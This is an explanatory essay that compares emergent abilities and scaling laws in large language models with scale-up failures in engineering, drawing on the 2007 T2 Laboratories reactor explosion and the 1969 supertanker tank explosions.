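# Emergent abilities in large AI models compared with failures in engineering scale-up

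## What changes with size, and what makes a surprise predictable

A language model with a hundred times the training of an earlier one can solve problems on which the earlier one scored no better than chance. A ship several times as long as a seaworthy one, with the same proportions, can break under its own weight. Both are results of scale-up, the building of a larger version of something that already works at a smaller size. How much anyone could have learned about the large version by studying small ones depends partly on whether the relevant properties change steadily or abruptly with size, and partly on whether the builders ran the tests and used the theory that existed.

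### Scale and loss in language models

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions.

Scale has three measures here: the number of parameters N, the number of tokens of training text D, and the training compute C, counted in arithmetic operations. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to pass one token through the model, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters, so C ≈ 6ND. Chinchilla, a 2022 model that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists at 70 billion parameters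 and 1.4 trillion tokens, therefore took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations to train.

Researchers usually measure progress during training by the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every candidate. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came, averaged over a long test text. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 20 for the right token, and a loss of 2.4 to 1 in 11.

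Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and plotted the loss against each measure of scale. The loss fell along smooth curves, and the shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent. A curve of this sort, which researchers fit to past models and which relates loss to compute, model size or data, is a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form, which in slightly different letters is

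L(C) = a + bC^(−k).

Here a is a floor that the curve cannot go below, however much compute is used. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) identifies it with the entropy of natural text. Most sentences can continue in more than one way, so even a perfect predictor is sometimes wrong. The constant b sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and k sets how fast it falls.

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 2, b = 1 and k = 0.1, and that compute is measured in multiples of a small pilot run. The pilot has a loss of 3.00. Ten times the compute gives 2.79, a hundred times gives 2.63, and ten thousand times gives 2.40. Each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining distance to the floor of 2. Further improvement takes much more compute, but anyone who knows the three constants can calculate the gain before paying for the large run.

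People who use a model mostly care about downstream tasks such as arithmetic or coding, which are measured with a metric (the rule that turns answers into a score) instead of the loss. The loss averages over every token in a long text, and a skill like adding two numbers affects very few of them. Kaplan and colleagues warned from the start that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in what a model can do, much as the smooth growth of an economy doesn't show which inventions produced it.

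### Why an enlarged structure is a different structure

In physical machines, geometry alone guarantees that something will change with size. Doubling every length of a solid object multiplies each area by four and the volume by eight, because area is a product of two lengths and volume a product of three. Weight is proportional to volume, while the strength of a column or rope is proportional to its cross-sectional area. So a stone column of doubled dimensions has eight times the weight pressing on four times the area, and the stress in the stone doubles. At ten times the size, the stress is ten times as high, but the stone can withstand no more stress than before.

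Galileo made this argument in *Two New Sciences* (1638). As the engineer Henry Petroski (2006) recounts in *Patterns of Failure*, the book opens with anecdotes of large ships and obelisks that broke up spontaneously, although their builders had carefully scaled them up from successful smaller ones. The builders' mistake was to keep the same proportions. An animal scaled up to twice its height weighs eight times as much. To support that weight, its leg bones need eight times the cross-section, so they must be about 2.8 times as thick rather than twice. This is one reason elephants have thicker legs for their height than deer.

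The small structure shows little visible sign that a larger one would fail, since a column stands whether it is loaded to a tenth or nine tenths of its crushing strength. Stress rises steadily with size, but behaviour changes abruptly when stress reaches a threshold. Size has a similar effect on heat. A heap of damp hay generates heat throughout its volume and loses it through its surface, so a small heap stays cool, while a large enough heap of the same hay can catch fire.

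Geometry lets engineers calculate such thresholds. The stress at the foot of a straight column equals its density times gravity times its height, so a stone that weighs 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre and crushes at 50 megapascals (about 500 times atmospheric pressure) fails at a height of roughly two kilometres. A very slender column buckles sideways at a much lower height, so an engineer who considered only crushing would overestimate how tall it could safely be. Each failure mechanism, meaning each physical or computational process by which a system fails, depends on size in its own way.

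### Letting a small test stand for a large machine

Engineers can often learn about a large machine from a small version of it if they hold the right dimensionless numbers constant between the two. These numbers are ratios in which all the units cancel. The physicist Edgar Buckingham gave the general rule, now known as the pi theorem, in 1914. If n quantities matter to a problem, and their units are combinations of k independent basic units, then any physical law that connects the quantities reduces to a relation among n − k dimensionless numbers.

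Take the drag on a ship's hull of a given shape. Suppose that it depends on the ship's speed V and length L, on the density ρ and viscosity μ of the water, and on gravity g, which governs the waves. With the drag force R that makes six quantities, built from three basic units (mass, length and time), so three dimensionless numbers are enough:

- the drag coefficient, R/(ρV²L²);
- the Froude number, V/√(gL), which governs how the hull makes waves;
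- the Reynolds number, ρVL/μ, which compares the inertia of the moving water with its viscous friction.

The theorem implies that the drag coefficient depends only on the Froude and Reynolds numbers. A model hull a few metres long, with the same shape and the same values of both numbers, must therefore have the same drag coefficient as the ship. Engineers can tow the model along a tank, measure the force on it, and calculate the force on the full-size ship by multiplication.

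Nobody can match both the Froude number and the Reynolds number at once with a small model in water. Consider a 1:25 model of a ship that travels at 10 metres per second. To match the ship's Froude number, the model must go slower by the square root of 25, at 2 metres per second. To match its Reynolds number in the same water, the model must go 25 times faster than the ship, at 250 metres per second, which no towing tank can do and which would make the Froude number far too high. Matching both would require a liquid whose viscosity, relative to its density, is 125 times lower than that of water, and mercury's is only about nine times lower.

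William Froude, the naval engineer the number is named after, worked around this in the 1870s. He towed the model at the speed that matched the waves, estimated its friction separately from tests on flat planks, and subtracted it. The pi theorem gives the factor for scaling up the remainder, which is mostly wave drag (15,625 for the 1:25 model). He then added the friction for a full-size hull, which came from a curve fitted to the plank measurements rather than from a proof.

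The theorem also cannot show that a quantity is missing from the list. Surface tension has almost no effect on a ship but strongly affects a toy boat, so a tank test with too small a hull measures a force that is irrelevant at sea. Omitting an effect is more dangerous when it is negligible in the model and large in the ship. Language models also have ratios without units. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. This is a rule for allocating compute and has no theorem of similarity behind it, so holding the ratio fixed does not make a small model behave like a large one.

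### Derived laws and fitted curves

The square-cube relation follows from geometry, so it holds even at sizes nobody has built. A fitted curve only summarises measurements, so using it beyond their range means assuming that whatever produced the pattern will continue.

The invented example above shows how the bet can go wrong. Suppose the true law is L = 2 + C^(−0.1), but a forecaster leaves out the floor, as Kaplan and colleagues did, and fits a plain power law. Fitted through the pilot run and the tenfold run, the curve is L = 3C^(−0.0308). At a hundred times the pilot, it gives 2.60 instead of the true 2.63, a gap that small differences between training runs could hide. At a million times, it gives 1.96 instead of the true 2.25, which is impossible because the loss can't fall below the floor of 2.

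Kaplan and colleagues knew that their scaling laws had to break down at some point. Their law for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than their law for data allows, and they estimated that this happens at very roughly 10¹² parameters, give or take about a factor of ten. They also conceded that, without a theory, it was hard to tell when to trust the laws.

Kaplan and colleagues' fits implied that someone with a hundred times more compute should make the model about 29 times larger and the training text only 3.5 times longer, but this conclusion did not last long. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow equally, about tenfold each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with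 280 billion parameters, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of downstream tasks. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for loss, which has separate terms for model size (N) and data (D): L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Loss still fell smoothly with scale, as Kaplan and colleagues had found, but the wider set of experiments changed the advice on how to divide compute between size and data.

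Theory can sometimes explain a scaling law that was first found by fitting data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, present what they describe as the first theory to predict a scaling law's exponent from measurable properties of text, for the case where data is the limiting resource.

1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). The sampling noise in a text of P tokens shrinks as P^(−1/2). A link is detectable only where it exceeds the noise, so a model can make use of context up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
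2. The more context a reader has, the less uncertain the next token. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^(−γ).
3. Put the usable distance from the first step into the second, and the excess loss falls with data as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the two measured exponents (γ = 0.325, β = 0.88) give a predicted slope of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted slope is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained models from scratch, and the learning curves agreed with both predictions, within error, over most of the range they fitted.

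The result is narrow. The usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, the two exponents are power-law fits to data, and γ came from the losses of trained models (though several different designs gave the same value). The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to exploit whatever context is within reach, which is not true of every design. Because its assumptions are explicit, a forecaster can check beforehand for conditions where it should fail, such as when the usable distance approaches the longest text the model can take in. The theory covers only loss, so it cannot be used to predict when a model will learn a skill such as addition.

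### Emergence

*Emergence* is the usual word for something new that arrives with size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses it for cases when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior", and defines an emergent ability more narrowly as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. The paper adapts the general definition from *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022), which reserves "phase transition" for sharp changes. Both trace the idea to an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

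Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, argued that everything may well obey a few fundamental laws, but that someone who knows those laws cannot necessarily work forward from them to the behaviour of large things. His first example starts with ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens. A quantum effect turns it inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same form and twice the weight, and inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier again, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms keeps its handedness permanently. The same laws apply throughout the series, but inversion slows until it no longer matters. The molecule then has a permanent shape, a property that the theory of ammonia would not have suggested. Anderson described the transitions in really large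 collections of atoms, such as crystals, as mathematically sharp.

Anderson expected such forward derivation to be "all but impossible" in general, but his own best case shows only a long delay. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals, for 30 years before they explained it. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines emergence by novelty alone (the whole has a property that its parts lack) and notes that nobody has established unpredictability as either necessary or sufficient for it. Evidence that an ability is emergent therefore does not establish that nobody could have forecast it.

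In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defines one kind of unpredictability precisely. He calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but can be derived only by simulation, that is, by running the rules one step after another. His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A pattern of five live cells called the R pentomino sprawls across the grid in all directions, and the only known way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. It settles into a stable state after 1,103 steps, within a region of 51 by 109 cells.

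A weakly emergent property is therefore predictable in principle, but forecasting it takes about as much work as running the process itself. Regularities across many cases can take less work to predict. No general shortcut shows whether a given random starting grid will soon produce a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. But anyone who runs enough random grids can measure how often this happens and forecast the frequency for the next thousand. A scaling law is likewise a dependable statistical regularity in a process whose details nobody can derive.

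Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that the lack of a shortcut is too weak a condition by itself, and that the large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list of the parts captures them. This seems right, since a meaningless jumble of cells at step 500 may also be underivable except by simulation. The harder problem for forecasting is that Bedau's definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even about the R pentomino, he claims only that no shortcut is known. If an ability of a neural network is weakly emergent in his sense, the only sure way to discover it is to train the network. From the outside, this looks the same as a case where a shortcut exists and nobody has yet looked hard enough to find it.

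### Four kinds of surprise

Because "unexpected" covers so much, it helps to ask of any surprise what its victims lacked.

| Kind | What was missing beforehand | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | An available test that nobody ran | A bakery installs an oven three times the size, bakes no trial batch, and sells loaves with raw centres on opening day. |
| Unapplied | Use of knowledge that already existed | A farmer stacks damp hay in one huge heap, though the farming manual on the shelf gives the safe size. |
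| Mis-modelled | Correct inputs to a correct theory | An engineer uses the right formula for a library floor, enters the weight of office furniture instead of books, and the floor sags. |
| Unknown | Both the test and the theory | A glassworks casts the largest disc ever made, and it cracks a year later through a slow change in the glass that no one had ever recorded. |

The labels describe what people knew or could have found out at the time, so the same physical event can get different labels at different dates. The danger was unknown to whoever built the first haystack large enough to burn, but not to the farmer in the table. More than one label can fit a single event, as when a designer enters a wrong number that a cheap test would have exposed. A test counts as available only if it could have shown the effect at a size and cost the builders could manage. A towing-tank run at the wrong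 Reynolds number does not count for an effect that depends on friction. Building the full-size machine does not count either.

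## A chemical reactor: T2 Laboratories, 2007

A reactor used to make a petrol additive exploded on 19 December 2007 at T2 Laboratories, a small chemical company in Jacksonville, Florida. The blast killed four employees, injured 32 people and threw debris up to a mile away. The reactor's contents produced heat faster than its walls could carry it off, much as happens when a large heap of damp hay catches fire. The fullest account is *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents.

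### From one litre to 2,450 gallons

The additive, MCMT (methylcyclopentadienyl manganese tricarbonyl), raises the octane rating of petrol. T2's two owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, ran a solvent-blending business, and neither had worked with reactive chemical processes. In 2000 and 2001 the chemist developed a recipe from old patents and ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor to establish the chemistry and find the best yield. The mixture occasionally needed heating but never cooling. The chemist told the investigators he saw no extreme release of heat.

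T2 then bought a second-hand reactor of 2,450 US gallons, about 9,300 litres. Production took three steps, all in this vessel, and the accident happened in the first. The operator pumped in a liquid hydrocarbon (methylcyclopentadiene, or MCPD) and a solvent, diglyme, and a colleague loaded blocks of sodium metal by hand. Hot oil in internal pipes melted the sodium, which reacted with the MCPD and gave off hydrogen and heat. At about 300°F (149°C) the operator switched off the heating and let the reaction warm the mixture further. At about 360°F (182°C) he started injecting water into a jacket around the vessel, where it boiled and carried heat away as steam.

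T2 added cooling to the first step only after the first full-size batch, in January 2004, got hotter than expected. Batch 5 then went out of control, and Batch 10 also overheated. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches and never repeated one to isolate the cause. After Batch 11, the engineer wrote to investors that the plant had started up successfully. In July 2005, at Batch 42, the company increased its batch size by a third, and the Board found no record of any new analysis.

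At 1:23 pm, during Batch 175, the operator reported a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The investigators considered contamination, wrong quantities and excess heating, and concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. They could not determine which part of the cooling system had failed. The reactor's cooling jacket depended on a single pipe from the city water supply, so a blockage or one stuck valve could disable it, and T2 replaced such parts only after they broke.

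### Why the large reactor needed cooling

The volume grew about 9,300 times. By the square-cube relation, a vessel of the same shape is then about 21 times as wide (the cube root of 9,300), and each litre of mixture has about 21 times less wall through which to lose heat. (T2's two reactors did not have exactly the same shape, so the factor is approximate.)

Reactions speed up steeply as they get hotter. If this one had produced heat at a fixed rate, the larger vessel would only have settled at a higher temperature. The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov worked out the consequence of this speeding up in 1927–28. His theory of thermal explosion compares the rate at which a reaction produces heat with the rate at which the vessel loses it, both per unit of volume.

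The first is the rate at which the reaction produces heat, which is proportional to e^(−E/RT). T is the absolute temperature, R is the universal gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per degree), and E is the activation energy, the energy molecules need to react. The second is the rate at which the walls remove heat, χS(T − T₀). T₀ is the wall temperature, S is the wall area per unit of volume, and χ is the rate at which heat passes through each unit of wall area per degree of difference.

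Plotted against temperature, heat removal is a straight line and heat production is a curve that bends upwards. When S is large, the line is steep and crosses the curve twice. The lower crossing is a stable temperature because, if the mixture warms a little, the walls remove more heat than the reaction adds and the mixture cools again. Above the upper crossing, the reaction adds heat faster than the walls remove it, and the temperature runs away. As S shrinks, the line becomes less steep and the two crossings move together until they meet at the point of tangency. If S is any smaller, production exceeds removal at every temperature and no steady state exists.

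At the point of tangency, the two rates are equal and so are their slopes. The slope of the curve is its height times E/RT², and the slope of the line is χS. Dividing one equation by the other gives the critical temperature excess:

T − T₀ = RT²/E.

If a hypothetical reaction has an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole and the vessel walls are at 177°C (450 K), the mixture cannot stay at a steady temperature much more than 17°C above the walls.

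Cartwright (2020), in *Thermo-kinetic explosions*, gives the condition as a single dimensionless number, the Semenov number ψ. If H₀ is the heat that the reaction would produce per unit of volume at the temperature of the wall, then

ψ = H₀E/(χSRT₀²),

and the mixture explodes when ψ exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. The threshold comes from the same balance of heat. Let θ be the temperature excess as a fraction of RT₀²/E. For small excesses a steady state requires ψe^θ = θ, and this equation has no solution once ψ is above 1/e.

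Because S is in the denominator, a vessel 21 times as wide has a Semenov number 21 times as high, other things equal. Suppose the invented reaction has ψ = 0.02 in a one-litre flask. Its temperature settles about a third of a degree above that of the walls, a difference a chemist could easily overlook. In the larger vessel ψ is 0.42, and the temperature cannot settle at all. In an unstirred mixture, where heat travels only by conduction, the corresponding number grows with the square of the width, so it would rise by a factor of 441. T2's reactor had a mixer, which puts it closer to Semenov's case.

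Semenov (1942), in *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion*, stressed that this abrupt change occurs even though the speed of a reaction rises continuously with temperature. The jump comes from the balance between heating and cooling. The temperature at which a mixture ignites therefore depends on how heat escapes, although chemists had often treated it as a fixed property of the substance. A value measured in a small flask does not carry over to a large tank.

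Semenov's theory does not account for a reaction using up its ingredients. *Thermal instability and runaway criteria* (2012) describes this as a serious fault for reactors with material flowing through them. T2 ran a closed batch, but its operators let the mixture heat itself and changed the cooling as they went, so the conditions were never steady. The theory explains why the large vessel needed cooling and why losing that cooling was so dangerous. Anyone designing the cooling system would still have had to measure how much heat this mixture gave off, and how fast.

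### The reaction that the laboratory never reached

Sodium's reaction with MCPD releases heat, but above 390°F (199°C) the sodium also reacts with the solvent, diglyme, and releases far more energy. The chemist's laboratory runs never went above 380°F. According to the Board, the first step in the plant normally ran at about 350°F, which left a margin of 40°F (22°C). The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*, teaching material from an industry group within the American Chemical Society, puts the routine temperature higher, at up to about 190°C. It also recommends, as a general rule, keeping batch reactors at least 100°C below the temperature at which a known runaway begins.

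The investigators produced this second reaction with only about 50 grams of material, using reaction calorimetry, which measures the heat and gas that a reacting mixture gives off. An ordinary flask of the same size loses its heat to the room, but their test cell loses very little through its walls. In Semenov's terms, χS is close to zero, so the small sample heats up much as it would in the middle of a large tank.

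The results depended heavily on the type of cell. Six tests in a small open apparatus showed two bursts of heat, but evaporating liquid carried heat away, so these tests did not show how violent the reaction could become. Six more tests used a 116-millilitre cell with stronger stirring, closer to conditions in T2's reactor. The cell was open in two of these tests and sealed in four. One of the sealed cells leaked and gave no result.

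| Contents of the 116 ml cell | Cell | Peak temperature | Peak pressure (psig) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2's recipe | Open | 698°F | 97 |
| T2's recipe | Open | 671°F | 78 |
| T2's recipe | Sealed | 887°F | 1,512 |
| T2's recipe | Sealed | 1,222°F | 1,788 |
| Sodium and diglyme only | Sealed | 1,282°F | 1,598 |

(Psig is pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure.) All three sealed cells in the table burst. The last test contained no MCPD, which showed that the second reaction came from the solvent. At its fastest, T2's recipe heated up by 2,340°F (1,300°C) per minute, and the pressure rose by 32,000 psi per minute.

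Those rates explain why the reactor's rupture disk did not save it. A rupture disk is a plate that bursts at a set pressure and lets the contents escape before the vessel fails. T2's disk was four inches across and set at 400 psig. The vessel's original builder had designed it for 1,200 psig in 1962. At the fastest rate in the test cell, pressure rises from 400 to 1,200 psig in a second and a half. The Board judged that once the second reaction had begun, a disk of any size set at 400 psig would probably have failed to save the reactor.

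The same four-inch disk set at 75 psig would probably have prevented the explosion. It would have burst during the first reaction, and the MCPD and diglyme would have boiled off through the vent, removing heat and fuel before the mixture reached 390°F. This setting would not have interfered with production, because the operators held the pressure at 50 psig during that step. The engineer had sized the disk for the hydrogen he expected in normal operation, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone at T2 had considered a runaway reaction.

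### The study that a consultant advised

Chemical companies have a standard procedure for finding such cases before they build, called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the design one section at a time and asks, for each flow, temperature, pressure or level, what would happen if there were none of it, too much, too little or the reverse. The team then records each deviation's possible causes, its consequences and any existing protection against it.

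A HAZOP team considering "no cooling water" in T2's jacket would have examined the single supply pipe and its valves. The team would then have needed to know how hot the mixture could get without water, but T2's files did not contain that information. A HAZOP can show that a team lacks a measurement it needs, though it cannot itself reveal an unknown reaction. The Board thought that a thorough HAZOP would probably have identified the need to test the reaction and to examine the limits of the cooling and pressure relief. One of T2's design consultants had advised a HAZOP during scale-up, but the investigators found no evidence that T2 performed it.

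### What kind of surprise

The second reaction best fits "untested" among the four kinds of surprise. Both instruments the investigators used were commercially available, and the test would have cost very little compared with the plant. It is less clear what T2 could have learned by reading. The Board found no published information specific to the reactive hazards of making MCMT, although a 1960 patent suggested that sodium and diglyme react slightly above T2's normal temperature. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable goes further and describes the breakdown of diglyme near 200°C in the presence of strong bases as known chemistry. Careful reading might have revealed the danger, but a sealed-cell test would have been a much more reliable way to find it.

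The need for cooling was "unapplied" knowledge. Semenov's theory was more than seventy years old when T2 designed its plant. In 2000, the year the chemist began his test batches, Britain's Health and Safety Executive published guidance on scale-up, which included examples of accidents in full-scale processes that had seemed uneventful in the laboratory. From Batch 1 onwards, T2 didn't need to extrapolate from a flask, because its full-size reactor had already overheated.

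Scale seems to have contributed to the explosion, but so did negligence. T2 had three warnings in ten batches, skipped the study its consultant advised, neglected maintenance, and increased the batch size without any recorded check. In *CSB Finds T2 Laboratories Explosion Caused by Failure of Cooling System* (2009), Robert Hall, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's lead investigator, said that the company had failed to recognise the hazard despite a number of near-misses.

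These criticisms of T2 are fair, but they don't explain why about 110 laboratory batches showed no sign of the danger. The same careless people could have kept making MCMT in a one-litre flask without losing control of the reaction, because the flask had no cooling system that could fail. A careful company would have faced the same change in heat balance at 9,300 litres, but would have measured it and designed for it. The danger came from the larger scale, and T2 failed to notice it through negligence. Calling T2 negligent also implies that it could have foreseen the accident, which supports the case for predictability.

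It is harder to judge how blameworthy the ignorance was. The Board identified the root cause as a failure to recognise the hazard. The engineer's last actions are consistent with that finding. He told an employee that he expected a fire, motioned people away, and went back to a control room 50 feet from the reactor, where he died. His training may not have covered runaway reactions. In a 2006 survey of 180 chemical engineering departments at American universities, 11 per cent required undergraduates to study process safety, and another 13 per cent offered it as an option.

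Other companies made the same mistake. MFG Chemical, in Georgia, tried out a process in a 30-gallon vessel and in 2004 moved to a 4,000-gallon one, which would have about a fifth as much wall per gallon if the two had similar shapes. Like T2's chemist, the company had focused on yield in its laboratory tests, along with cutting costs, and the tests did not reveal a second, heat-producing decomposition. The reaction ran away in the first full-size batch, and the toxic vapour sent 154 people to hospital. Concept Sciences, in Pennsylvania, went from a 10-gallon pilot plant to full production, and its first full-size batch exploded in 1999, killing five people. Investigators examined these cases because they had gone wrong, so they show that other companies made T2's error, but not how often companies enlarge a process without trouble.

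The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) gives the widest count, listing 167 serious accidents with uncontrolled reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of these killed 108 people in total. Runaway reactions made up 35 per cent of the accidents, and most of the others came from causes such as mixing incompatible chemicals. More than 90 per cent of the accidents involved hazards already documented in literature available to the industry.

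That last figure suggests that such accidents usually involve existing knowledge that was not applied, but the data have large gaps. The Board drew on more than 40 sources, none of them complete, and warned that its collection was only a sample, too limited to show rates or trends. Causes were recorded for only a fifth of the cases, and over 60 per cent of those involved poor identification or evaluation of hazards. The Board asked the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, to start recording reactive accidents systematically. According to the Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, OSHA began collecting such data in 2014, and the Board closed the request as satisfied in October 2021.

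## Very large oil tankers: the tank explosions of 1969

Three new oil tankers had explosions in their cargo tanks in December 1969. Tests on a small copy of a tank would not have revealed the danger, because the voltage that builds up during washing depends on the tank's size. The danger at T2, by contrast, could be found at small scale, since investigators needed only about 50 grams of the mixture to produce the reaction that destroyed the plant.

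### Three ships in three weeks

Marpessa, Mactra and Kong Haakon VII were tankers of about 210,000 tonnes deadweight, the weight of cargo, fuel and stores that a ship can carry. Their generation was more than twice the size of the largest earlier tankers, which had been 100,000 tonnes, according to Riviera's *The evolution of mobile inert gas systems in the tanker trade*. On each ship, a centre tank of more than 24,000 cubic metres exploded while the crew were cleaning it with jets of water. The American Petroleum Institute's *Tanker Accident Study* (1970) called the circumstances "remarkably similar". Marpessa sank, and Auke Visser's International Super Tankers, an enthusiast's website, lists two dead.

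Crude oil leaves a sludge of oil and wax in the tank. The sludge can amount to 0.3 per cent of the cargo, according to *Clue to oil-tanker blasts*, a N.Z. Press Association newspaper report of August 1971. A cargo of 200,000 tonnes would then leave 600 tonnes. Crews therefore washed the tanks between voyages. An emptied tank also contains a mixture of oil vapour and air that can burn, and the investigators had to find out what had ignited it.

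### Narrowing down the ignition source

J. F. Hughes, a researcher at the University of Southampton, reviewed the investigation in a lecture to marine engineers in December 1979. *Electrostatic Charges On Board Ships* (Hughes, 1980) lists spontaneous ignition, sparks from metal striking metal, crew mistakes and static electricity among the early suspected causes. The International Chamber of Shipping, an association of shipowners, soon discounted deposits such as iron sulphide, which can catch fire by themselves in air, as a cause. By August 1971 the research had cost more than £1 million, and Shell's scientists in the Netherlands had found that washing fills a tank with electrically charged mist.

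The mist alone did not seem able to start a fire. When Shell's team lowered earthed probes (metal rods connected electrically to the tank wall) into it, they saw faint discharges, called coronas, of about 0.001 millijoules. Igniting oil vapour takes about 0.2 millijoules, 200 times as much. Coronas are common during washing. Hughes, Bright and colleagues found them in the laboratory wherever water dripped (*Study of Electrical Discharges in a Charged Water Aerosol*, 1973).

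The American oil industry and the U.S. Navy's research office sponsored a separate study by the physicist Ernesto Barreto. In *The Oil Tanker and the Charged Mist*, Barreto (1972) concluded that a corona in a tank could not grow into something more dangerous. The corona releases ions (charged molecules) that attach to nearby droplets, and the resulting pocket of opposite charge shuts it off. Barreto also ruled out lightning. Unlike a thundercloud, the mist in a tank is surrounded by earthed walls, and coronas at the tank's fittings drain the mist of charge long before the field is strong enough for lightning.

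That left a hot spark between two separate conductors, one of which had stored charge and could release it all at once. A ball 4.5 centimetres in radius, charged to 6,600 volts, could ignite a gas mixture across a gap of about two millimetres. Barreto therefore mainly suspected a falling object that had picked up charge.

The washing water could supply such an object. *Electrostatic Charge Generation During Tank Washing* describes tests of several sparking mechanisms, some done in a 12,000-cubic-metre tank on shore. It reports that the cleaning jets produced separate masses of water, which act as conductors not connected to the hull. In ignition experiments, masses of water produced sparks strong enough to ignite mixtures of oil vapour and air.

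### From a water jet to a spark

The proposed sequence has five steps.

1. A washing machine fires up to 180 cubic metres of water an hour at up to 40 metres per second, and the jet breaks up against the wall. In water, positive and negative ions lie at slightly different depths below the surface, so when thin films tear apart the fragments carry unequal charges. The coarse drops end up with one sign and the fine mist with the other. Sea water usually leaves the mist positive and pure water leaves it negative, a reversal that Barreto could not fully explain.
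2. The coarse drops fall. A drop 0.4 millimetres in radius reaches the bottom of a 24-metre tank in about 15 seconds. The fine droplets stay in the air for hours, and turbulence from the jets mixes them evenly.
3. The charge that remains creates an electric field throughout the tank. Ladders, beams and other earthed fittings that project into the mist concentrate this field.
4. A slug of water breaks away and falls through the mist. It takes some charge from the roof as it detaches, sweeps up charged droplets and collects free ions. Near a fitting, the strong field also pulls positive charge towards one end of the slug and negative charge towards the other. Hughes calculated that this last effect contributes most.
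5. As the slug passes close to the fitting, a spark jumps the gap. If the vapour and air are in the right proportions, they ignite.

Hughes gives measurements from ships during and just after washing, made in tanks whose atmosphere could not burn. The field was about 30 kilovolts per metre and the charge density about 10⁻⁸ coulombs per cubic metre. The potential in the middle of the tank was about 40 kilovolts. (Potential is the energy needed to bring a unit of charge from the earthed wall to a given point.)

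The energy of the spark is roughly half the slug's charge multiplied by the potential. At 40 kilovolts, 0.2 millijoules therefore requires only 10⁻⁸ coulombs, as much as one cubic metre of the mist contains. For the main charging effect, Hughes gives

q = 3.8 ε₀ E l^1.5 a^0.5,

where E is the field at the fitting, l is the slug's length, a is the radius of its rounded tip, and ε₀ is a physical constant, 8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre. An invented slug 30 centimetres long with a tip radius of 2 centimetres, in a field of 30 kilovolts per metre, acquires about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ coulombs. Its spark would release nearly 0.5 millijoules, and the field close to a real fitting is stronger than that.

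### What a larger tank changes

Barreto found almost the same charge density throughout a tank during washing, which makes the effect of size easy to estimate. Take a spherical tank of radius R, filled with charge of uniform density ρ. At a distance x from the centre, only the charge closer to the centre contributes to the field, which is ρx/(3ε₀). Adding up the field from the centre to the wall gives the potential at the centre:

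V = ρR²/(6ε₀).

| Volume of tank | Radius of sphere | Potential at centre, for ρ = 10⁻⁸ C/m³ | Field at smooth wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m³ | 1.4 m | 0.4 kV | 0.5 kV/m |
| 12,000 m³ | 14.2 m | 38 kV | 5.3 kV/m |
| 24,000 m³ | 17.9 m | 60 kV | 6.7 kV/m |

The calculated 60 kilovolts for a ship's tank is reasonably close to the measured 40, given that the charge density is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The calculated field of 6.7 kilovolts per metre is well below the measured 30, but the calculation uses a sphere with no fittings, and a field meter held in the mist concentrates the field as a ladder does. Barreto allowed for this concentration when he compared theory with eight readings from a centre tank of the 200,000-tonne tanker Pegasus. The measured fields were 1.08 to 1.73 times the predicted ones.

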